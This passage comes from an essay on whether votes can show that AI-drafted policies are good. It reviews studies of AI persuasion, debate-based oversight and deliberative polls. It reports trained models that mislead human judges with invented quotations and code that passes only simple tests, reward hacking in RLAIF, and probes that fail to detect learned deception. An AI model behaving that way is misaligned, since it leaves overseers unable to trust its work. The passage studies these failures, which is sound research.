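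El and Zou tested one of their models on real people, but with sales pitches instead of speeches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices. That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9-point gain in simulation, which suggests that skill learned on simulated audiences can carry over to people. The share of that model's pitches flagged as misrepresenting the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that were not flagged.

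That result may be the more awkward one for an observer, because a city that checked its leaflets for invented figures and found none would not have ruled out the problem. In the earlier bell-curve example, 5 extra points for every ordinance would lower the likelihood ratio of a win from 2.2 to about 1.7, even if every leaflet were accurate. This is only a rough guide, since a gain over another speech for the same candidate is not the same as a gain on a ballot.

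### Answers that people had minutes to check

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in which a system could improve either its answers or its arguments. It is now mostly of historical interest, because it used small models from 2023 and critics have found serious faults in it. The researchers trained language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare approval with correctness.

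People then judged work that the models had produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. The false approval rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, rose sharply. The last column of the table assumes, generously, that people approve every right answer. It shows how confident someone who starts at 50% could then be, at most, that an approved answer is right.

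| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False approval rate | Highest possible confidence after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 68% → 59% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% → 61% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 77% → 68% |

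Faults in the trained model's work were harder to find, even though the judges on the programming task spent slightly longer on it and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up quotations, but the trained version's were more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people relied on running tests. One of its programs passed all four tests a judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

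Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training didn't reward good explanations, so people often said they were unsure about correct answers. False approval rose much less than under the other training. Similarly, a city that trained its system on injury figures alone might get better ordinances but leaflets that won fewer votes.

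Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading output with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its output is sound. The same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that another team had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a secret trigger. On the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading habits that a system picks up in ordinary training.

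### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report problems they found in this work's code while trying to build on it. On the reading task, the training software cut each story down to a few hundred words. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the originals and judged that about 87% of the cut versions did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. During training, therefore, the system usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so the system could learn almost nothing except how to sound convincing.

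Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the one that used general chatbot preferences as the reward. They gave the full story to both the system and the reward model, switched to a newer version of Llama, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the full story.

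The original authors defended the missing information as part of the design, since real evaluators often lack time to check long documents. They have a point, because a panel that rates an ordinance after reading only the leaflet is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. But the paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and Chandna and colleagues are right that a developer would normally treat such severe cuts as a bug.

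Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the test with human judges in their rerun, so nobody knows whether people would still approve more wrong answers after the repaired training. The programming result also stands for now, because they did not rerun that task. They did find that the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they suspect that a tight limit on program length encouraged dense, unreadable code. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

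### Statements that a group will endorse

Approval means something slightly different when people endorse a description of their own views. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) presents a system that writes such descriptions, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses those predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

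In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the system's statements as clearer and less biased. Successful statements kept the majority's position but acknowledged objections. Participants' views also moved closer together.

Residents are good judges of whether a statement reflects what they think, so their endorsement is good evidence that the system summarised their group fairly, but much weaker evidence that the group is right. If most members believed that a lower limit would cut injuries by half, a faithful statement would include that forecast, even though the system had done nothing to check it. It is also unclear why members' views converged. They may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have moved towards a well-written paragraph they had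 all read.

Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, studied what happens when an AI votes on people's behalf. They took proposals on contested issues from Tessler and colleagues' collection and added others on which experts largely agree. Four language models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each outcome would serve the person in the short and long term, and voted for the better one. The researchers assigned these roles through instructions alone, without training the models.

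When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, they generally moved towards expert opinion. Averaged across the models, support for allowing genetically modified food rose from 78% to 99%. But they also moved towards the models' own opinions on questions that experts have not settled. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Some models also moved away from expert opinion. Economists mostly favour free trade, yet one of Anthropic's Claude models raised support for higher tariffs from 63% as a delegate to 99% as a trustee, while one of OpenAI's lowered it from 64% to 3%.

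This is a warning for any city that wants to test its ordinances on simulated residents. A hundred simulated delegates might give a fair forecast of the vote, which would show whether the ordinance is popular. If a hundred simulated trustees all say yes, their votes are closer to one opinion repeated a hundred times, because every judgement came from the same model. If that model also drafted the ordinance, their approval is hardly evidence that the ordinance is good.

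### What voters could try, and what they could check

Democratic AI is the most encouraging of these experiments, but the absence of a pitch may not be the only reason. Before voting, players in its sharing game had already watched the others respond for ten rounds. When a rule drove the richer player to stop contributing, the poorer players saw their own payouts shrink. By contrast, voters in Dal Bó and colleagues' study had to predict how others would respond to a new policy, and they often got it wrong.

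No experiment has separated the two advantages. Koster and colleagues ask whether people would have voted differently if someone had explained the rules in words, and they expect that the answer would depend on the wording. The AI's rule could accurately be described as one that "rewards everyone who makes a fair effort" or as one that "gives almost nothing back to anyone who contributes less than half". A system trained to win votes would soon learn to use whichever description won more votes.

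More time to check probably helps too, although the evidence is thin. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the code. They approved fewer wrong answers than judges on the reading task, who had three minutes. The tasks differed too much to attribute this to the extra time, and on both tasks, training the system made the judges worse at spotting errors. What judges choose to check may matter as much. Most tested programs with a few simple cases. The system was also rewarded for passing two simple cases, so it learned to pass the kind of test that people were likely to write. If the city's panel always looked at an ordinance's cost and the length of an average trip, training would favour drafts that did well on those two figures, regardless of their effect on injuries.

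Checking also works only if the relevant facts are available, as Chandna and colleagues found when they restored the missing stories. The city could, at little cost, give the traffic and injury records to both the drafting system and the people or models that rate its drafts. A better ordinance would then at least have a chance of being rated above one that merely has a better leaflet.

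## Observation: real votes, their results and AI-written proposals

Players in the sharing game knew within half an hour how each rule affected them, but real voters may wait years to see the effects of a policy they voted for. Anyone studying whether popular policies turn out well has to wait just as long. Very few AI-written proposals have been put to a real vote, so most of the evidence concerns human politics.

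### Democracy and growth

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. The research follows countries from 1960 to 2010 and defines the long run as roughly 30 years (summarized in ProMarket, 2018).

Dictatorships often collapse during economic crises, so new democracies tend to start out in a slump they did not cause. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by comparing each country with its own past and accounting for how its income was already moving before the change. They found similar effects with two other methods. One gives more weight to comparisons between countries that had looked equally likely to democratise, and the other uses regional waves of democratisation. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer than nondemocracies after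 five or six years, and that the 20% gap takes about 25 years to open.

A gain of 20% over 25 years is about 0.7% a year. It reflects thousands of decisions, most of which never went to a popular vote and some of which could have been terrible. The gain might come from voters' power to remove bad governments, or from the higher taxes and investment that Acemoglu mentions, even if voters were poor judges of any particular proposal.

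The study also compares democracies with other kinds of government, whereas the observer of the speed-limit vote needs to compare proposals that won with proposals that lost. A democracy whose voters approved everything on the ballot could still grow faster than a dictatorship if its politicians feared the next election and drafted proposals more carefully. But a win there would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would not be evidence that a proposal was good.

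### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters reward the more useful of two policies. The two were US government spending on disaster relief, mostly direct payments to people who had suffered losses, and spending on preparedness, such as flood protection. They matched both kinds of spending to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties, comparing each county with itself at other elections and adjusting for national swings.

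The president's party did better in counties that had received more disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on its vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, while relief did nothing to reduce later damage. The government shifted its spending towards what won votes, going from 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election. Criticism of how it had treated disaster victims also pushed it towards relief.

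The $15 figure is an average, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next project might be worth less than those the government had already chosen. Relief also went disproportionately to counties that already supported the president's party, which could have made it look more effective at winning votes than it was. Healy and Malhotra therefore controlled for each county's previous vote.

2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* draws on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor to argue that voters want preparedness funding more than legislators assume. Both findings could be true, because people can favour flood defences when a pollster asks and still overlook them on election day. A family knows when it has received a relief cheque, but it cannot see the flood that a levee prevented. About half of the estimated benefit of preparedness also arrives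 after the next election. An AI system that drafted disaster budgets and learned from these votes would have put nearly all the money into relief.

### Sharks and other bad luck

Voters might also respond to events that no policy caused. In July 1916, sharks killed four people off New Jersey, and that November Woodrow Wilson lost the state while winning re-election. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that the attacks cost him about ten percentage points in the beach communities, according to the history site Bunk. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Blind Retrospection Electoral Responses To Drought, Flu, and Shark Attacks* (2012), they claim more broadly that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks if they can somehow hold the government responsible for the event or for dealing with it.

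Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined 97 fatal shark attacks between 1872 and 2012 and found little sign that they hurt presidents or their parties. They also questioned the New Jersey result. Neighbouring coastal counties tend to swing together for political reasons unrelated to sharks, so several beach counties moving against Wilson is weaker evidence than it seems. Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* reports that Achen and Bartels had calculated about a one in 100 chance of getting an estimate as large as theirs if sharks had no effect, and that Fowler and Hall's correction raised that chance to about one in three.

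Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that it was a "profound misreading" to say they think shark attacks influence presidential elections in general. They hold that irrelevant events can matter when people suffer large economic losses and blame the president for them. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed both sides' replies in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back* (2019) and concluded that the burden of proof lies with Achen and Bartels. He wrote that a person can believe sharks mattered in 1916 even if the data don't really show it. Fowler and Hall seem to have the better case, at least on the sharks.

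This dispute matters less to an observer of a policy vote than its fame suggests. In the earlier bell-curve example, where good ordinances average 55% support and bad ones 45%, a win has a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Suppose that luck also moves every vote up or down, typically by ten points, as much as Achen and Bartels estimated for the beach towns. Good ordinances then win 64% of the time and bad ones 36%, so the ratio falls to about 1.8. A favourable description that adds only 6 points to every ordinance would reduce the ratio more, from 2.2 to 1.6, because luck sometimes defeats a bad ordinance, while the description always raises its support.

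### Measures that barely passed

The best evidence on policies adopted by referendum comes from local votes on borrowing for school buildings. *The Value of School Facility Investments* (Stephanie Cellini, Fernando Ferreira and Jesse Rothstein, 2010) compared California school districts that narrowly passed such measures with districts that narrowly rejected them. These districts should be alike in most respects, so later differences between them probably come from the buildings.

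House prices were the independent standard. If buyers think better schools are worth more than the extra property tax, prices rise after a measure passes. Prices rose enough to imply that buyers valued each dollar of construction at $1.50 or more. By this standard, the measures that barely passed were good policies.

By the same reasoning, many of the measures that barely failed were also worth passing. The method works only because narrow winners and narrow losers are alike, so once an observer knows a vote was that close, learning whether the measure passed gives almost no evidence of its quality. California required a two-thirds majority for these measures, later reduced to 55% for many of them, so those that narrowly failed still had the support of most voters, who were often right. In Alonso and Câmara's model, a demanding threshold can force a proposer to provide better evidence, but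 here it also blocked buildings that were worth having.

House prices are only one possible standard. In *What Works and for Whom?* (2024), Barbara Biasi, Julien Lafortune and David Schönholzer used close votes across many states to compare types of project. Spending on basic systems such as heating and ventilation raised test scores but not house prices, while spending on athletic facilities raised house prices but not test scores. Someone who had not chosen a standard beforehand could call either kind of project a success.

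### Proposals written by AI

In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He told the Associated Press that he had submitted the text without changing it or telling his 35 colleagues that ChatGPT had written it. The council passed it unanimously in October. Rosário revealed its origin in late November, after it had taken effect, and said the proposal would never have reached a vote if he had revealed this earlier. The council's president at first called the episode a dangerous precedent but later accepted that drafting laws with AI would become common.

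The secrecy makes this a cleaner case in one respect, because the councillors could not trust or distrust the text for having been written by a chatbot. But Rosário had chosen the aim himself, and his colleagues knew he was the sponsor. The aim was also easy to support, since victims of theft would plainly benefit while the cost of new meters would be spread thinly over everyone else. The vote shows that a 2023 chatbot could write an ordinance acceptable to a council. Whether the ordinance was good depends on matters such as how much it cost the water department and whether residents took less care of their meters, and nobody seems to have published a study of these.

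An Italian experiment should eventually provide much better evidence. Le Primarie delle Idee ("the primaries of ideas") is an online platform, launched in April 2026, where registered users write policy proposals and other users discuss, support and vote on them. Galasso and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Democracy*, registered a field experiment with several random assignments, including these:

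- They directed some users to write with an AI assistant, which helps turn a concern into a concrete proposal through conversation, and others to write alone using a template. Users could ignore the assignment.
- Among those who used the assistant, some got a version that led them through fixed steps and others got an open-ended one.
- Some users saw a tag on each proposal showing whether its author had used AI, and others saw no tag.

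The proposal phase ran from 25 June to 20 September. In the final vote, from 2 to 6 October, users could rank up to three of twelve broad policy themes. Some users first received AI-framed advice about which theme to consider. Galasso and colleagues had posted no results when they last updated the registration on 13 October. The trial is due to run until the end of January 2027.

The experiment can show whether AI help makes proposals more popular, and whether it still does when readers know about it. It is less suited to showing whether it makes them better. Three language models will score each proposal's quality from 0 to 12, with a third of the points for appeal to voters and another third for clear language. An assistant that only polished the prose could therefore raise both the quality score and the number of supporters. The remaining third, for complexity, comes closer to policy quality,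 though language models may also give higher scores to text that a language model helped to write. None of the registered measures covers the effects of carrying out a proposal.

### AI in the 2026 campaigns

Most uses of AI in politics so far have been on behalf of human candidates. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. In October, Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cited a finding that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI.

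Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large persuasive effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report described five, none of which reached much of a real audience.

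His most useful evidence is about chatbots that text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as personally "pretty against AI". According to Tadepalli, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

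Given those figures, the laboratory effect could be real and still be too small to see in the election results. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation shifted opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. If every voter who replied to the campaign's chatbot had become 21 points more likely to support its candidate, support among all the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points. If only those who stayed for an hour had shifted that much, the gain would have been less than 0.1 points.

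Tadepalli explains the gap similarly. People in experiments have agreed to pay attention, while voters can ignore a text message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects it to be hard to turn persuasive ability into real-world influence. But some experiments measure actions as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, again among people already in the conversation.

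The argument from polls is much weaker. The ads ran for months, so they could have moved voters before the final polls, which would then have included their effect. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. The ads also weren't a test of the conversations that worked so well in the laboratory. Most of these contests were between candidates with party labels, and Kalla and Broockman had found that ordinary campaigning has no average effect in such contests either. A vote on an unfamiliar ballot measure would have been a better test.

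Voters also consult chatbots on their own initiative. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes data showing that people ask for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote. However, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that some chatbots were recommending candidates. Campaigns have noticed, and *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes Jordan Haines, of the liberal-leaning group Run for Something, as saying that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. If he is right, a campaign that can't get voters to answer its own chatbot may still influence them through one they already use, and that influence would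 be a common cause that is hard to see from outside.

For the speed limit vote, the city can count from its records how many residents talked to its chatbot, which is far easier than inferring from the result whether the chatbot persuaded people. If only 2% of voters talked to it, the chatbot can hardly explain a win with 58% of the vote.

### The proposals that lost

Even a long record of votes and outcomes has a gap, because a proposal that loses usually never takes effect. Suppose a city has voted on 100 ordinances, 60 passed, and 45 of those turned out to be good. An observer might conclude that a winning ordinance has a 75% chance of being good. That is a fair estimate for the next ordinance from the same authors, but it says nothing about whether the voting helped. The answer depends on the 40 that lost:

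| Good ordinances among the 40 that lost | Good ordinances win | Bad ordinances win | Likelihood ratio of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 1 |

The two cities have identical records of what passed and how it worked, but a difference appears when an AI system takes over the drafting. If only one in five of its ordinances is good, a win raises the probability that an ordinance is good to 43% in the first city and leaves it at 20% in the second. Both figures assume that the AI's leaflets are no more persuasive than the old ones.

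Some policies that lose a vote in one city are adopted in another. But cities that adopt a lower speed limit may differ from those that reject it. For example, they may already have had more crashes or been about to rebuild their junctions. A fall in injuries after the vote could come from the limit, the new junctions or an unusually mild winter, and an observer who sees only the total can't tell how much each contributed.

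A track record is harder to use when the author is an AI, because by the time the record is long enough to be informative, the system it describes may no longer be drafting anything. Nobody can judge the speed limit without two years of injury figures, and developers may replace the system that wrote it several times in that period. Outcomes from Porto Alegre would be evidence about ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

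## Tests that keep the policy fixed and change the case made for it

A city can find out how much of the 58% came from the case made for the speed limit without waiting two years for injury figures. Officials can show the same ordinance to randomly chosen groups of residents, give each group a different account of it, and ask how they would vote. This test measures how persuasive the accounts are, not how good the policy is, because participants don't find out what the limit would do to injuries.

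### Five ways to vary the case

The simplest test compares the AI system's pitch with a neutral summary written by someone who gains nothing from the result. The summary should be about as long as the pitch, or the test will partly measure how much residents had to read. Neutrality is harder to achieve, as complaints about Pennsylvania's official ballot wording showed, but the city could ask one supporter and one opponent of the limit to approve the text.

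Officials can also describe the ordinance's predicted effect in two ways, telling one group what share of injuries it will prevent and another what share will still happen. If a majority supports the ordinance under only one description, the wording decides the result. If support is about the same under both, the result does not depend on how the forecast is worded, though it may depend on other parts of the pitch.

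In another test, residents read the pitch together with a reply from an equally able advocate for a no vote. The advocates need to be equally able because Chong and Druckman found that a strong argument still moves people who also hear a weak one against it. Since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI persuaded people more than elite debaters did, the opponent may have to be another AI system. It should have the same traffic data and word limit, because in the theory of competing persuaders, competition guarantees little when one side cannot examine the other's evidence.

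The city can also compare a quick vote with one that residents take after a balanced briefing and a discussion. A control group should vote at the same two times without the briefing or discussion. Otherwise the city could mistake a shift caused by a fatal crash between the votes for an effect of the discussion.

Finally, one system can propose the ordinance while another, whose developer does not reward it for yes votes, explains it and answers questions. If support drops when the second system explains the ordinance, the proposer's explanations were probably slanted toward getting it passed. The two systems should come from different developers, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

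### A worked case

Suppose officials divide 3,000 residents at random into three equal groups and get these invented results:

| What residents read | Support | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's pitch | 58% | 55% to 61% |
| A neutral summary | 47% | 44% to 50% |
| The pitch and an equally able opponent's reply | 44% | 41% to 47% |

The gap between the pitch and the summary is 11 points, though allowing for chance it could be from about 7 to 15. This supports the claim that the pitch added a good deal of support, and probably that the ordinance would not have had a majority without it. The drop from 58% to 44% also supports the claim that the pitch wins only when nobody answers it. The 3-point difference between the summary and the contested version is weak evidence, because chance could easily produce it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that small, the city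 would need about 4,300 people in each group.

In the earlier bell-curve example, good ordinances average 55% support under a neutral description and bad ones average 45%. An observer who starts with a 50% chance that the ordinance is good, and mistakes the 58% for neutral support, would raise that chance to 69%. Using the 47% instead would lower it to 43%. The opponent's 44% can't be used in this calculation because the example gives no averages for good and bad ordinances that face an opponent.

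The test may also produce larger gaps than the campaign, because people who join a test read what officials give them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion had little effect, largely because it seldom came up. If only a fifth of voters saw the pitch and the rest relied on the summary, these figures would imply 49% support. An actual result of 58% would then need another explanation.

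### Good arguments persuade too

The 11-point gap fits manipulation, but it fits equally well if the pitch gave residents relevant facts that the summary left out. Suppose a neighbouring town adopted the same limit and its injuries fell by a third. If only the pitch mentions this, some residents vote yes because they know more, and the 58% is the better-informed vote.

The defence would be stronger if people were much easier to persuade of true things than of false ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found little sign of this. Students answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth helped only when a student was already very confident. When students weren't told which answers were right, an assistant that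 had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right 38%, with no reliable difference. With feedback after each question, the figures were 21% and 67%. Voters mostly get no such feedback. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that an AI was more persuasive than paid humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, so it raised quiz scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones.

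*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how strongly successful persuasion indicates that the adviser is right. People judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, and a single AI adviser then argued for an assigned verdict. The adviser changed the person's mind 75% of the time when it was right and the person was wrong, and 51% of the time when it was wrong and the person was right. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, so an observer who was 50% confident in the adviser's verdict would become about 60% confident after seeing it change the person's mind. This supports the defender's argument, but only weakly.

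Checking the pitch's accuracy would also help separate good arguments from manipulation. The city could have traffic engineers check every claim, remove the false ones, restore missing context, and test the corrected pitch on a new group. The engineers would have to look for omissions as carefully as for false claims. If support fell from 58% to 49%, most of the 11 points had depended on errors or omissions. If it stayed at 57%, the defender's explanation would be much more plausible.

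The other test is whether support survives rebuttal. In the worked case it did not, which counts against the pitch. If support had stayed at 55% after a good reply, it would be more likely that the neutral summary had left out something important. But an opponent can mislead people too, so the engineers should also check the reply, and the system should get a chance to answer it.

Officials could also ask the same system to write the case against its own ordinance. If that cut support from 47% to 36%, the system could move residents equally far in either direction, and its success with the original pitch would be weak evidence that the ordinance is good. An uneven result would be harder to interpret, because the system might argue less persuasively against the ordinance due to its own leanings rather than the ordinance's merits. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More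 Persuasive*, had four models argue about 145 moral and political questions before an AI judge. The models won more often on the side they had favoured beforehand, even though another AI rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer.

### Judges who hear one advocate or two

AI safety researchers have done the most detailed studies of the opposing-advocate test, which they call debate. They hope it will let people supervise AI systems that know more than people do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who does not know the answer picks one. Researchers usually compare this with a single advocate that argues for the right answer half the time. Because the questions have known answers, researchers can measure whether a second advocate makes judges more accurate, not just whether it changes their minds.

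The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now old. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, while the advocates could read and quote from them. A tool marked each quotation that really appeared in the story. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question, 78% when they heard one advocate, and 88% when they heard two.

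Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model expected to work best. This is close to what happens to a system that learns from votes. AI judges became less accurate when they heard one such advocate and more accurate when they heard two arguing against each other. Khan and colleagues caution that the result relies on verified quotations, because without them an advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story.

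Later experiments used people who already had opinions. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies such as supersonic aircraft, and about half of them started with a false belief. The last two columns of the table convert final accuracy into the likelihood ratio of one person's verdict, assuming judges are equally accurate about true and false claims.

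| Experiment | Accuracy with one advocate | Accuracy with two | Ratio with one | Ratio with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% | 0.95 | 1.4 |

In the two later experiments, hearing one advocate did not make people more accurate than before. Adding a second advocate helped in all three experiments, but the benefit shrank as the setting became more like politics. The bottom row may slightly overstate the benefit of debate, since that group started well below chance and had more room to improve. The gains in the middle row came partly from people keeping answers that were already right. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a lone adviser, compared with 9% under debate.

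But a contest still rewards rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit, and only 30% of readers could identify that side. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI model. Accuracy was 63% when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories could explain part of that gap, since there were only four and each kept the same speaking order, but the gap is still a good reason for a city to randomise the order.

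The length of an argument can also affect whether it wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Trained alone, the stronger model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. When the team also trained an opponent to convince the judge that the solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early runs without a word limit, the opponent wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left too little room to explain a real fault.

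*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) supports the test that separates the proposer from the explainer. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, the critic lowered the judge's false approval rate by 7 to 10 points without making it reject many more correct answers. A single critique gave almost all the benefit. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them. An independent explainer would likewise do little for residents if it knew no more about traffic than they did, or if they accepted its claims without checking them.

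The judges in those last two experiments were AI models, which are poor substitutes for residents here. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small open model's from 72% to 48%. Debate may also be the wrong format for people who find the subject hard. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. The weakest AI judges did 6.3 points better with the cooperative format, while stronger ones did about 3 points worse. A city could test both formats on a few hundred residents before choosing one.

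### A weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin has spent decades testing how a quick vote compares with a considered one. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a balanced briefing, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same questionnaire in private. Participants don't try to reach a consensus. A deliberative poll comes close to directly measuring one standard that Estlund's definition allows, which is what the same residents would choose after a long, well-informed debate.

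One example is America in One Room, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). It brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group of 844 answered the questions at home. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing. Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals.

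*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties moved closer together on 20 of those 26. Some shifts were as large as 40 points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed. Participants moved right on the economy and left on the other four subjects. A 40-point shift means that an ordinary poll or a quick vote can be a very bad guide to what the same people would think after hearing both sides.

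The change in opinion does not mean that the later opinion was correct. Two parties can move closer together and both end up further from the truth, and no measure in the experiment would detect this. The organisers also chose which arguments went into the briefing. A year later, participants who planned to vote favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, but a sceptic might wonder whether something about the weekend, or about who agreed to travel to it, favoured one side.

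It is also unclear which part of the weekend changed people's opinions. Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information barely changed their opinions. But in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate and then discussed it in groups were no more accurate after the discussion (62%) than before it (63%). Discussion may change opinions without improving them, at least on questions of fact, so a city should measure support after the briefing and again after the discussion.

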